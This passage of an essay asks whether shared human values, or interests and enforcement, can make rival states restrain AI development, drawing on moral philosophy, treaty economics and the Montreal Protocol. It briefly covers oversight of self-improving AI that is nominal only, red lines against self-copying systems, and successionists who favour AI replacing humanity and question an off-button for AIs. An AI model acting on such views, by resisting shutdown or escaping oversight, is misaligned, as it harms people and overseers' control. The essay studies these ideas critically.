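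Taylor also doubted that people need a common name for the value behind their shared rules. "Dignity" may be too Western and "well-being" too vague, but he thought people could agree on conduct without either term. Such a consensus does require real support from within each tradition, and UNESCO's survey provided little of that. Julian Huxley, UNESCO's first director-general, had invited the Indian writers Humayun Kabir and S. V. Puntambekar to broaden the inquiry. In Goodale's reading, they showed that a Muslim or a Hindu could support the conventional liberal view, but not that this view was consistent with Islamic or Hindu tradition.

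In his 1994 book *Thick and Thin*, the American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that people begin with a detailed, "thick" morality learned in a particular society, rather than with a few simple rules to which each culture adds its own details. They discover the "thin" part they share with outsiders only on special occasions, such as a crisis. Walzer recalled watching marchers in Prague in 1989 who carried signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". He understood at once that they wanted officials to stop lying and the police to stop making arbitrary arrests, though he might have disagreed with them about how to run a health service.

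On Walzer's account, a thin morality is most useful for condemning gross wrongs. It could support a rule against releasing an engineered plague, but it would not settle how much medical research governments should give up to make such a release less likely. That depends on thick moralities, which differ between governments.

### Agreement on AI

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, used Rawls's approach to consider whose values AI systems should follow. In his 2020 article *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, he argued that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true moral theory and build it into their systems. People disagree about which theory is true, so building one in would impose it on many who reject it. Human rights might already have enough support around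 the world to provide some of these principles. Another method would be to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society or moral outlook. A third would combine people's actual views, for example by voting.

Gabriel was writing about how AI systems should behave, which is only part of the problem of restraint. Two governments could accept the same fair principles for their AI systems and still race to build more powerful ones.

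*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, published the same year by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and their co-authors, dealt more directly with relations between rival regions. It argued that people often underestimate how much of the mistrust between the West and East Asia comes from misunderstanding rather than fundamental disagreement. To reduce misunderstanding, it recommended translating important documents and exchanging researchers. Where real differences remain, it said, countries do not need the same standards for every use of AI, and can sometimes agree on practical matters while disagreeing about abstract values. For example, two governments that disagree about privacy may both want to prevent a military AI system from starting a war by accident. This approach is closer to Sunstein's than to Rawls's, and has the advantage of not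 relying on general principles that governments may interpret differently.

### Two public appeals

In September 2025 Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former heads of state and employees of leading AI companies. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI systems and their users must never cross, and to enforce them. They warned of engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations, so people with different fears could sign. The organisers suggested possible red lines, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the choice to governments.

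The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised a month later, was more specific. It called for a ban on superintelligence, to be lifted only with scientific consensus and public support. The Pro-Human Declaration later included the same ban and conditions. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement too, as did Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers say could cause human extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt was more worried about companies that would use AI to get people hooked and sell them advertising.

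Beck and Bengio later joined Bannon and Rice in endorsing the Pro-Human Declaration, whose supporters also had different reasons. Hardin quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace the human person and the family. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, warned that AI companies would eliminate jobs and concentrate power in the hands of a few billionaires.

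In Sunstein's terms, the Statement on Superintelligence combines two kinds of agreement. The ban is a fairly definite outcome that people can support for different reasons, but the conditions for lifting it are more like "a margin of safety", and as vague as those in the Pro-Human Declaration. The statement also includes no measurable threshold for superintelligence and no means of verification.

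These gaps matter little while all the signatories think the conditions are unmet. If most scientists declared superintelligence safe, Russell's stated reason for the ban would disappear. Someone who had signed to protect human work would still have as much reason to support the ban, but would have to hope that the public remained opposed to superintelligence.

### When a rule is unclear or becomes costly

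People often settle hard cases by asking what a rule is for, and those who adopted it for different reasons may give different answers. Two governments might agree, for example, that no AI system may improve itself without human oversight. Suppose a laboratory has an engineer approve each change its AI proposes, but the changes are too complicated for the engineer to understand. A government that wanted the rule to prevent a loss of control would not count this as oversight, while one that wanted someone to be legally responsible might accept the engineer's signature. Each government could accuse the other of cheating while sincerely believing that it has kept its word.

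Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how people who disagree about an abstraction turn to particulars, which suggests that the negotiators should be more specific. The two governments might agree that a named person must be able to stop any training run, or that an AI system may not start one above a certain size. Similarly, nobody needs a theory of punishment to see whether a driver broke a speed limit of 60 miles an hour. For cases that no rule covers, lawyers can reason by analogy from cases already decided.

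This works best for things inspectors can measure. Sunstein's judges have the authority to end a dispute, but no court has that authority over rival powers' AI programmes. Technical progress can also make a precise limit obsolete. If developers learn to build a dangerous system with a smaller training run, negotiators will have to ask what the original limit was for, and their different reasons will matter again.

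Rawls called agreement on principles "worthless" unless people also agree on how to assess the evidence when applying them. He wanted citizens to rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings. Two governments can count missiles this way without sharing a philosophy, but it is harder for them to judge the danger of an AI system that nobody has built yet, because scientists disagree about it. The Statement on Superintelligence deals with this disagreement by calling for a ban that stays in place until scientists agree. Anyone who shares Jonas's view of how to weigh forecasts of disaster will find that reasonable.

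Countries may also abandon a rule once it stops serving their interests. An official who supports a pause in AI development because her country is behind may want to end it once her country takes the lead. Rawls argued that people who support a rule on moral grounds will keep it even when the balance of power shifts in their favour, and that people who first accept it as a truce may come to support it on moral grounds too. But he expected this change to take generations, among people who lived under the same institutions and could see one another keeping the terms. An AI treaty would have to survive its first years without that kind of trust.

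Different reasons can also make a rule more durable, at least within one country. If new research convinced safety experts that superintelligence was harmless, trade unions and churches might still support a ban on it, and a government would find the ban hard to repeal. Having different reasons helps much less between two rival countries, because a treaty can collapse as soon as either government loses its reason for keeping it.

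## The case that interests and enforcement matter more than shared values

Political realists think states act mainly on power and interest, so they expect any treaty to fail once a government loses its reason for keeping it. Realists can accept that people are decent and their moral convictions sincere, but they think these convictions have little effect on how states treat one another.

### Niebuhr and Carr

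In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that groups behave less morally than individuals. He accepted that individuals have some natural sympathy for others and that reason can teach them to weigh other people's interests fairly against their own, but he thought groups were much worse at both. People sympathise most easily with those whose needs they can see, and few citizens meet the foreigners their government harms. Moral behaviour also requires self-criticism, but a nation tends to treat its internal critics as disloyal.

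Niebuhr argued that personal virtue can make nations more selfish. "Patriotism transmutes individual unselfishness into national egoism", he wrote in a passage quoted in PEN America's *The Self-Deceptions of Empire*. People regard loyalty to their nation as noble because it requires more of them than loyalty to themselves or their families, so they give it without conditions. The government can then use their devotion against outsiders. For example, an engineer might work nights on a military AI system out of love for her children and her country, and so speed up the arms race.

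Niebuhr thought that people's care for others usually stopped at their country's border. This view directly challenges the religious leaders of 1993, who hoped that people would extend the care they learn at home to all of humankind. He concluded that relations between groups depend at least as much on their relative power as on the merits of their claims, so justice between them requires some coercion. He was also wary of moral language in diplomacy. According to the Carnegie Council's summary of a later essay on Niebuhr, such language draws attention away from statesmen's real motives when they use it without self-criticism.

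The British historian E. H. Carr, a former diplomat, developed this suspicion in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). According to The National Interest's *E.H. Carr*, he attacked beliefs common among supporters of the League of Nations, including the idea that all states had a common interest in peace and that their interests were basically in harmony. Carr replied that some states wanted to keep the existing order without fighting and others wanted to change it without fighting, so both could praise peace while wanting different things. British politicians found it easy to equate peace with the good of the world because peace preserved Britain's position. Carr did not think they were lying, because he thought powerful people readily come to believe that what is good for them is good for everyone.

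A global limit on AI development could raise the same suspicion. If only a few countries have advanced systems when the limit takes effect, the others may have to depend on them. The limit might still benefit everyone, but a government outside the leading group would have reason to ask who chose its timing.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

Niebuhr thought justice between groups required coercion, but no world government exists to coerce states. The economist Scott Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that countries are free to stay out of a treaty or leave it, and no third party can make them obey. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing. Each country must do better by joining and complying than by staying out, and if the treaty threatens punishment, the other members must be willing to carry it out.

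Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, sets three tests for a climate treaty: countries must join, they must comply, and the treaty must require large cuts in emissions. A treaty can easily pass one or two of these tests without passing all three. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, for example, required Canada to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. Canada's emissions were 30 per cent above that target in 2005, and it withdrew from the treaty in 2011. The penalty for missing a target was to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent of the shortfall. But a country could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to it, or miss the target again.

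Barrett finds that cooperation is often hardest to sustain when countries have the most to gain from it, because deterring free riders then takes harsher penalties. Harsh penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them too, so threats to impose them are less credible. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, though three may be too many for one problem while 200 count as small for another.

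### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. By the mid-2000s global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent, according to Sunstein in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007).

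Sunstein attributes much of this success to American self-interest. The Reagan administration was divided over strict controls until its Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, even by the industry's own estimate. The council and the Environmental Protection Agency both expected ozone loss to cause more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165. The United States would have gained by making the cuts alone, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

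American companies also had less to lose than their competitors. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, which gave its producers a reason to look for substitutes. DuPont, the world's largest CFC manufacturer, had once dismissed the ozone theory as speculation, but in 1986 it endorsed international limits. Sunstein considers its reasons unclear, but thinks it probably worried about its public image and saw a chance to sell the replacements.

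Other countries had more reason to stay out. A poor country could have kept using cheap CFCs while others protected the ozone layer for it. The protocol gave such countries more time to comply, and from 1990 it also covered their costs through a fund to which rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. It banned members from trading CFCs, and products containing them, with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers.

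The trade ban hurt countries outside the agreement more as more countries joined. Suppose that staying out saves a country 2, but costs it 0.5 in lost trade for each trading partner that joins. If three partners have joined, it loses 1.5 and is still better off outside, but if five have joined, it loses 2.5 and is better off joining. Once enough countries expect the others to join, each wants to join too, as in an assurance game.

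Barrett reports that the members never had to impose the ban. Countries believed the threat of a ban because the members would have gained by carrying it out, since factories could otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone the cuts. When Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, an implicit threat to restrict its trade was enough to change its mind.

Montreal is good evidence that rivals can cooperate without first becoming more compassionate. The comparison with Kyoto also supports the realists. The moral case for protecting the climate was strong too, but influential studies suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States much more than it gained, and the United States refused to ratify it. Still, ozone was an unusually easy problem, as Barrett acknowledges. The damage affected every country, and substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap. The companies that made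 CFCs were also best placed to sell the substitutes, whereas AI companies have no comparable substitute for superintelligence to sell.

### When fear of disaster is enough

Sometimes the danger itself can act as a penalty for failing to cooperate. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in forty groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to twenty chips, ten of which cost €0.10 each and ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students each proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but the pledges were not binding.

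The researchers ran four versions of the game with ten groups each. In some versions, the students knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. In others, they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. A spinning wheel chose the exact number after everyone had contributed.

| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average group pledge (chips) | Average group contribution (chips) |
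|---|---|---|---|
| Neither was unknown | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 |

When the threshold was known, a student's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine did their part, the tenth could spend €6 to avoid losing €15, so cheating made no sense. Ninety-eight per cent of the students contributed at least what they had pledged. Barrett writes in another paper, *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement".

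An uncertain threshold removed this incentive. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Because a catastrophe would cost each student €15, that reduction was worth €0.15 to each of them, or €0.20 with the usual payment of €0.05. A chip that cost €1 was therefore worth €2 to the group of ten but only €0.20 to the student who bought it. The students were back in a prisoner's dilemma, and about four-fifths of them contributed less than they had pledged.

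The students all came from the same university, so it is unlikely that those who broke their pledges simply had worse values. In a questionnaire afterwards, students who had known the threshold reported more trust, because they could see that the others had good reason to keep their word. This fits the realist view that trust between rivals follows from their incentives. But most students who did not know the threshold still contributed something, although self-interest alone would have led them to contribute nothing. The most common choice was ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply, which suggests that many people will help the group when it costs them little.

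Later experiments refined this result. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups could still cooperate when uncertainty about the threshold was small. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews such experiments and adds that even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold.

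### Detection and punishment

If fear of disaster does not deter racing, a treaty can add a penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing is worth 1 more than restraint whatever the rival does. Suppose inspectors detect a racing state with probability *d*, and other states then impose a penalty of *s*. The expected penalty for racing is *ds*, so restraint is the better choice when *ds* exceeds 1, even for a state that does not trust its rival.

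If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be greater than 2. If they catch only one in five, it must be greater than 5. Barrett's point about harsh penalties matters when detection is this low. With a detection rate *d* of 0.2 and a penalty *s* of 6, the expected loss is 1.2. But a state that thinks the others have only an even chance of going through with the punishment will expect to lose 0.6, and it will race. Better inspection would make a milder penalty sufficient. With a detection rate of 80 per cent, a penalty of 2 gives an expected loss of 1.6, and the others would find that penalty much easier to impose.

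Moral scruples still help. If they make cheating worth 0.4 less to a government, *d* times *s* only has to exceed 0.6. They also raise *d* when a scientist's conscience leads her to report a secret laboratory.

### Agreeing only on survival

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, apply a similar argument to superintelligence. In *Aligned to whom?*, the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they respond to the objection that people disagree about which values an AI should have. They argue that nobody can yet give an AI any particular set of goals, so a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. People disagree about religion and politics, but few want all life on Earth to end, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that is enough agreement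 for a ban.

They therefore advise governments to postpone discussing what humanity should do with a safe superintelligence. They argue that discussing it now makes superintelligence look like a prize when it is really "a suicide button". They want nobody to attach any other cause to the survival of humanity. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes a milder version of the argument in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He suggests that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get the two rivals to negotiate.

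A government that believed Yudkowsky and Soares would have no reason to race, even if a rival were racing. Their argument requires very little agreement about values, but it does require governments to agree about a disputed fact.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty for governments that do not trust each other. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training AI systems with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a little below the scale of several recent models, and would monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would track the specialised chips that training requires, admit inspectors and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. They would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions at first, and with stronger measures if those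 failed.

In terms of the penalty calculation, the draft relies mainly on a high *d*. Training an advanced system takes thousands of expensive chips, which are hard to hide. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a developer would need less than 1/200 as much, and inspectors would have to find far smaller facilities. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips.

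Nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system, so AI resembles the experiment in having an uncertain threshold. But the dilemma also depends on the size of the loss. If the students had stood to lose more than €95 instead of €15, it would have been worthwhile for a student to buy even a €1 chip once the group had reached 100. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone think the stakes are at least that high, but the dilemma remains for anyone who expects an ordinary industrial accident.

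### How much risk, and at whose cost?

Critics of the realist position can accept all of this and still argue that values determine what counts as an interest. Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. Suppose two governments agree that superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. On a simple expected-value calculation, going ahead is worthwhile if the loss from extinction is less than nine times the benefit if everyone survives. A government that thinks mainly of its living citizens, many of whom are ill or poor, might put the loss below that. One that counts every future generation would put it far above, and more research on AI would not settle the disagreement.

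Even the American decision on ozone involved a moral choice. Including deaths up to 2165 in an estimate means giving some weight to people not yet born. Sunstein notes that the government's analysis discounted future harms at a fairly low rate, which suggests some altruism towards later generations, though only of Americans. Barrett finds similar choices in the European Union's goal of limiting global warming to 2°C. Governments would have to decide whether to aim for a 50 per cent chance of meeting it or something closer to certainty, and whether to accept more nuclear power. Poor countries might want to put development first.

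Governments that doubt the danger may see no common interest to protect. In the early 1980s most European governments thought the evidence on CFCs too speculative to justify the cost of controls, and some officials accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". Britain, which exported CFCs, was among the leading opponents of controls. Attitudes changed after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Talks had started well before then. Elizabeth DeSombre points out that both the harm and the cost of preventing it were uncertain when they began. Governments therefore need not wait for proof before negotiating. But the ozone hole appeared while the damage was still reversible. Scher and colleagues think there may be no such warning with AI, and want governments to stop development before anyone has built a dangerous system.

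Some leaders still see AI as a prize. Greminger quotes Donald Trump as saying in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". A leader who believes this and a researcher who believes the winner will die both want their country to survive, but they would choose opposite policies.

A coalition convinced of the danger could pay the doubters to comply, as rich countries did under the Montreal Protocol, or threaten them with sanctions. Barrett thinks sanctions are fair only against free riders, who want a treaty's benefits without doing their share. A country that sincerely considers the danger remote is not a free rider, at least in its own eyes. In the proposed AI treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and other countries could reasonably suspect them of what Carr suspected of Britain. Carr did not think power was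 enough. He argued that pure realism gives people no goal to pursue and no grounds for judging anyone's conduct, and that an international order lasts only if the weaker states find it tolerably fair. The coalition would have to persuade those states that its view of acceptable risk should bind everyone.

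## The case that "common human values" hide real disagreement

When a powerful coalition asks weaker states to accept a limit based on its view of risk, it will probably tell them that the limit serves all humanity. Some critics distrust that claim because they think moral codes vary too much for humanity to share one. Others think powerful governments pass off their own values as everyone's. A few technologists reject the appeal to humanity altogether because they do not think human beings should come first.

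### Moral variety

The anthropologist Melville Herskovits, one of the critics who replied to UNESCO's survey, asked how a declaration of rights could be more than a list of Western values. In the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), he argued that people absorb the morals of the society they grow up in so thoroughly that they seldom notice it, and therefore tend to think their own way of life is the best.

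Herskovits drew three principles from this. First, respecting individuals requires respecting their cultures, because nobody can develop fully while powerful outsiders call their people inferior. Second, nobody has found a scientific way to rank cultures. Third, moral standards are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration based on one culture's code will not fit all of humanity. He wanted the UN to begin by recognising people's right to live by their own traditions.

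This proposal is hard to apply to societies that oppress some of their own members. Herskovits wrote that a person is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom, but a society that keeps slaves may define freedom in a way that excludes them. He knew that slave-owners had written the American Declaration of Independence. He hoped that people's deeper values would restrain their government when it oppressed its citizens or attacked weaker peoples, but this assumes that those values condemn oppression and conquest. His demand that everyone respect other cultures is also a universal moral rule, and not every culture teaches it.

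According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, Herskovits wrote in a personal capacity, though his text came to represent something like an official position. Anthropologists later moved closer to the UN's view, and in 1999 the association's members voted for a declaration in favour of human rights. The association now regards these rights as inherent in human existence, but it still holds that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of them on another.

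In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz looks for a moral rule with definite content that people everywhere accept, and finds none that convinces him. The most promising candidate is a rule against harming the innocent, but among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy did not count as a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from the next village. Other societies have accepted torture, painful initiations and endless raiding. Prinz concludes that the rule amounts to "Harm when and only when the pros outweigh the cons", which forbids only pointless harm. Requiring an overriding reason for harm does not help unless cultures agree on what counts as one, and they have accepted punishment, beauty, conquest and fun as reasons.

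He also finds that nearly all societies share goods but disagree about how much a person owes to others. When researchers asked people to divide a sum of money with someone who could reject the offer, Westerners typically offered about 45 per cent and the Machiguenga of Peru 26 per cent. Even incest within the immediate family was explicitly taboo in only 44 per cent of cultures in one large sample, perhaps because most people avoid it without needing a rule.

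If Prinz is right, agreement that harm is wrong helps arms negotiators very little. Nearly every government would accept that it should not kill foreign civilians without an overriding reason, but a government that builds hydrogen bombs thinks deterrence is such a reason.

Prinz admits he has not proved that there are no innate universal rules. He argues only that the obvious candidates are either not innate, not universal or not essentially moral. He also accepts that most cultures prohibit some harms, because a society that did not would fall apart. People who face the same problems often find the same solutions, which is how most cultures came to have clothing and marriage. Whether a rule comes from human nature or from necessity hardly matters for coordination. Countries that face a new common danger might therefore develop a new common rule, though with some technologies they may not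 get a second chance if the first rule fails. Prinz also relies on striking cases, and measurements across many societies are a better guide to how much morality varies overall.

### Disagreement and moral truth

Even if moral beliefs varied very widely, that alone would not show that no morality is correct. If one person thinks the Earth is more than four thousand years old and another denies it, one of them is wrong.

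J. L. Mackie, a philosopher who denied that there are moral facts, accepted this point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), he added that moral codes differ because they reflect different ways of life. People approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, he thought, not the other way round. This may well be true, but there could still be a fact about whether monogamy is good. At most, Mackie's claim shows that we can explain moral disagreement without moral facts.

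Some moral disagreements also go away on closer inspection. Two people may differ on the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters murder. Societies with different marriage customs may be applying the same basic principle in different conditions. Self-interest may make people resist a moral view that condemns what they want to do.

The more troubling disagreements are those that would remain even if everyone knew the facts and reasoned well. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found a possible example in the United States, where white Southerners were more likely than white Northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult. They traced this to settlers from herding societies, where a fierce reputation protected a man's cattle. John Doris and other philosophers think better information might not remove this difference, though they admit the evidence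 is tentative. Enoch (2009), in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism?*, concludes that some arguments from disagreement clearly fail. He thinks others seriously challenge belief in moral facts but depend only slightly on disagreement itself.

A humanist ethic could be correct and still fail to coordinate anyone. If morality required two nuclear powers to disarm but only one of them believed this, a disarmament treaty between them would fail. A shared belief that they must disarm would give the treaty a better chance, even if the belief were mistaken. Moral disagreement is therefore a much bigger problem for Hans Küng's claim that humanity already shares an ethic than for the ethic itself.

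### "Asian values"

Herskovits also objected on political grounds. He wrote that Europeans and Americans had used ideas such as the "white man's burden" to justify economic exploitation and to deny millions of people control over their own affairs. He conceded that many who set out to uplift other peoples were sincere, much as E. H. Carr had said in 1939 of British politicians who equated peace with the good of the world.

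Asian governments made a similar complaint when their ministers met in Bangkok to prepare for a world conference on human rights in Vienna. In the United Nations' *Bangkok Declaration* (1993), they agreed that human rights are universal but asked others to bear in mind each region's history, culture and religion. They opposed making development aid conditional on human rights and using rights as "an instrument of political pressure". They also wanted an end to double standards and more attention to poverty and the right to development. Poor countries had good reason to ask for these things. But the ministers also insisted on non-interference, which protected governments that imprisoned their critics.

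At Vienna, Singapore's foreign minister warned that universal ideals could be harmful if they masked real diversity. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own". Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew argued that East Asians had a fundamentally different idea of society and government, and that authoritarian rule had helped their economies grow.

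The Indian economist Sen (1997) replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* that about 60 per cent of humanity lives in Asia and that no set of values distinguishes them all from everyone else. Even Confucius, whom defenders of Asian values liked to cite, did not recommend blind obedience. When a disciple asked how to serve a prince, Confucius answered, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." He also thought a son should cover up for a father who had stolen a sheep. Loyalty to family and obedience to the state, both supposedly Asian values, can therefore conflict.

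Sen found arguments for tolerance in Asia long before the European Enlightenment. In the third century BC the Indian emperor Ashoka, horrified by the slaughter in a war he had won, called for tolerance towards everyone, including the forest tribes. In the 1590s, while the Inquisition was still active in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that nobody should interfere with another person's religion. Sen acknowledged that these rulers were not modern liberals. Akbar also ordered that a Hindu woman who had left home for a Muslim lover be returned to her father by force. But Aristotle, whom Westerners count as part of their intellectual heritage, also excluded women and slaves from the freedom he valued.

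Sen also disputed Lee's economic argument. Studies had found no consistent link between authoritarian rule and growth, and no independent democracy with a fairly free press had ever suffered a substantial famine. In response to the charge of Western domination, Sen pointed out that the people whose rights were in dispute were themselves Asians, so Western hypocrisy could not invalidate a Singaporean's claim to free speech.

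Sen's examples refute the idea that freedom is foreign to Asia. They do not show how most Asians rank freedom against order or prosperity, and he did not claim they did. He also left open who should decide what a shared value requires when governments disagree. That question became the main issue in China's later use of the language of shared values.

### Common values and universal values

In a speech at the UN in September 2015, Chinese President Xi Jinping named peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom as "common values of all mankind". In the UN text of the speech, he adds that the world is still far from achieving them. The summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2015) links these values to his call for a "community of shared mankind destiny".

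A Western diplomat could accept every word on Xi's list. But in 2013 the Communist Party circulated an internal warning, known as Document No. 9, against people who promoted "universal values". Document No. 9 accused them of presenting Western values as valid for every nation and class in order to weaken the Party's leadership. When Xi launched his Global Civilization Initiative in March 2023, he said countries should appreciate how different civilisations understand the common values and should not impose their own values or models on others. Chinese official usage thus distinguishes common values, which are goals that each state may interpret for itself, from universal values, which are standards that outsiders use to judge it.

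Articles in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, follow the same pattern. Huan (2023) describes the common values as the greatest possible convergence of interests among different systems and civilisations, which makes them sound more like terms between states than duties owed to individuals. He Yin (2025) writes in *China firmly promotes common values of humanity* that the UN's theme for that year, which included human rights, reflected a worldwide desire for the values on Xi's list, although that list does not include human rights.

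American governments have used "universal values" for nearly the opposite purpose. In its 2010 National Security Strategy, Barack Obama's administration said it would promote certain values worldwide, including free speech, freedom of worship and people's right to choose their leaders. This language supports dissidents and elections, and it rejects the claim that local tradition can excuse repression. Donald Trump's 2025 strategy moved closer to the Chinese position by seeking good relations with other countries without imposing democratic change that went against their traditions. The United States and China then agreed more about non-interference, but they continued to compete over AI.

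Governments that mean different things by the same words could have trouble with any treaty that requires inspection. A government that reserves the right to interpret "peace" for itself can sincerely endorse peace and still treat foreign inspectors as a threat to its sovereignty.

### Yuk Hui on technology

Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, argues that cultures also relate to technology differently. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he rejects the idea that all peoples have the same kind of technology and differ only in how advanced it is. He uses the word "cosmotechnics" for the way people's technical activities connect their picture of the cosmos with their morality.

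One of Hui's examples is a cook in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist book. The cook's knife has stayed sharp for nineteen years because he guides it through the gaps in an ox's joints instead of hacking at the bone. He says he cares more about the Dao, or the way of things, than about skill. Hui contrasts the cook's attitude with the modern European one that the German philosopher Martin Heidegger described, in which people treat nature as a stock of resources.

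If Hui is right, people who ask humanity to restrain "technology" may be assuming one culture's idea of it. They may think of it as a neutral power that people can use more or less of, while people from another tradition would first ask whether a way of making things fits the order of the world. Such traditions could provide their own reasons for restraint and ideas for building something different.

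But Hui also thinks that modernisation has drawn nearly every country into one technological system. Chinese and American laboratories train AI models by similar methods, and a pathogen spreads regardless of its makers' beliefs about the cosmos. He also doesn't want countries to retreat into national tradition. He discusses the Japanese philosophers of the Kyoto School, whose wish to overcome European modernity became tied to support for Japan's war. His argument may help people imagine what to build in the long run, but it offers less guidance to negotiators who must limit a technology their countries already share.

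### People who do not put humanity first

Transhumanists, including Max More in his reply to Bill Joy, want people to use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. They hope for much longer lives, greater intelligence and perhaps minds that run on computers. Most want some version of humanity to continue, so they can share humanists' goal of survival but disagree with them about what should survive.

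AI successionists go further and want AI to inherit the world. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel, describes a symposium that some of them attended in New York in September 2025. The organiser, the market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame further if it could create forms of bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine. On this view, the capacity for experience and moral value is what matters, and it doesn't depend on having a human body, so favouring humans is a prejudice like racism. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of such "speciesism" in 2015.

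Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, compares AIs to children. In an interview with David A. Price, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked if he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. Price called people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics" in the *Wall Street Journal*, as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

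The group appears to be small. Faggella told one guest, who wanted AI to remain a tool, that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. Samuel thinks most people would find successionism repugnant, but she does not consider it a fringe view in the industry. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, and a researcher from a major AI company told her he did not mind if humans failed to survive. Their attendance does not show that all of them agreed, or that their employers do. But the writer Jasmine Sun points out, in a podcast interview summarised by Qureshi, that few people can build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs matter a great deal.

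The payoffs used earlier show how one such person could undo an agreement. Suppose two companies face the same prisoner's dilemma, but the first cares about the human future and subtracts 2 from its payoff if either races. It would then hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. But successionists run the other company and subtract nothing, so they race, since they still prefer the 4 from racing alone to the 3 from mutual restraint. The first company now gets −2 from restraint and −1 from racing, so it races too. A law could stop both companies where an appeal to their common humanity would not, because people who reject the reason for a law may still obey it to avoid prison.

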